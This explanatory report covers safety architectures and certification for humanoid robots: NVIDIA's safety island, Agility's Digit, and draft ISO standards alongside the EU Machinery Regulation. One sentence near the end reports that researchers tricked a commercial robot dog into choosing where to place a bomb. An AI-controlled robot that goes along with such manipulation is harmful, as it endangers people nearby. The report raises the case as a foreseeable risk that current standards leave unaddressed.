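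As in the Simplex architecture, designers can give a small, simple component final control over motion. They then have to certify that component but not the large model that plans the robot's work.

NVIDIA describes a system of this kind for warehouses with cameras on the walls. AI software tracks people and vehicles, while a monitor checks for conditions that make the tracking unreliable, such as a blocked camera or dimmed lights. Another component discards reports that arrive too late. A finite state machine, a simple program like RoboGuard's automaton, then commands a stop or a change of speed. The state machine runs on a "safety island", a processor physically separate from the one running the AI, with its own power supply, clock and connections.

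Engineers can check every transition in such a program, but they can't use the same method on the AI that supplies its information. NVIDIA's example is a forklift that loads trailers. Its sensors sometimes mistake the trailer's walls for obstacles and slow it to a crawl. To prevent this, the state machine switches off the forklift's onboard safety system when the cameras show that the loading area is empty. It switches the system back on when a worker enters the area or the monitor detects a problem with the cameras.

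NVIDIA says this gives more reliable protection than onboard sensors alone. But if the cameras miss a worker and the monitor doesn't detect the error, the state machine will follow its rules and leave the forklift without its own protection. A learned detector is easier to justify when it can only add protection, for example by slowing a vehicle before a certified laser scanner would stop it. Digit 5's detector has to do more than that, because Agility wants it to replace the fence.

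NVIDIA runs a laboratory that inspects how other companies build NVIDIA's safety components into their products. Those companies then take the laboratory's inspection certificate to an independent body for final certification. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in products that use its hardware, but it says an American accreditation body has confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality. The humanoid robot Digit is going through this process.

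| Item | Status the companies report |
|---|---|
| An earlier Digit | Passed a test in November 2025 that Agility called "OSHA-recognized", after the US workplace safety regulator |
| NVIDIA's safety operating system | Certified to automotive safety standards |
| NVIDIA's safety island | "Capable" of SIL 3 |
| Digit's safety software and AI components | Inspection by NVIDIA's laboratory, with independent certification to follow |
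| Digit 5 near people without barriers | A development objective in November 2026 |

"Capable" means designers can use the processor in a SIL 3 function if the rest of the function is good enough. It doesn't mean that Digit 5 detects people with SIL 3 reliability. The earlier robot's test doesn't show this either, because Agility deployed that robot behind barriers.

### Standards still in draft

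In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots and how companies install them. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which would cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

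In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft that experts were still reviewing. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records a project, begun in March 2026, to prepare it as a European standard as well. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into a workplace.

ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies only where the public has restricted access or none. It would not cover a show at an amusement park or a humanoid in a family kitchen. For other settings, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482, which deals with service robots. A revision of that standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still unpublished in April 2026.

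ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but the EU Machinery Regulation is binding. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The text adopted in 2023 requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this requirement covers a detector that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

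Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, Claims Journal reports. ISO 25785-1 still has several stages to pass and will probably not be ready by then, so makers of humanoids will have to show by other means that a balancing robot meets the regulation's requirements.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that existing policies, including standards for industrial robots and laws on driverless cars, are insufficient for the risks of embodied AI. Their concerns include malicious use, mass surveillance and economic disruption as well as accidents. The standards bodies also see a gap, but define it more narrowly. The BSI proposal describes it as a missing standard for one class of machine.

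That approach suits falls and collisions because engineers can specify distances, forces and stopping behaviour for a known type of robot. It does less about malicious use. The ISO draft covers intended use and specified misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Researchers have tricked a commercial robot dog into choosing where to place a bomb, so manufacturers can foresee such attacks, but a rule about balance would not prevent them. Surveillance and job losses need separate laws.

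Dividing standards by workplace also suits general-purpose robots poorly. Agility Robotics says humanoids are blurring the line between industrial and service robots. A humanoid that unloads a lorry behind a shop and then carries a bag to a customer would leave the scope of ISO 25785-1 once it entered the shop. ISO is working on requirements common to both kinds of robot, but the standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is still a working draft, an earlier stage than a committee draft.
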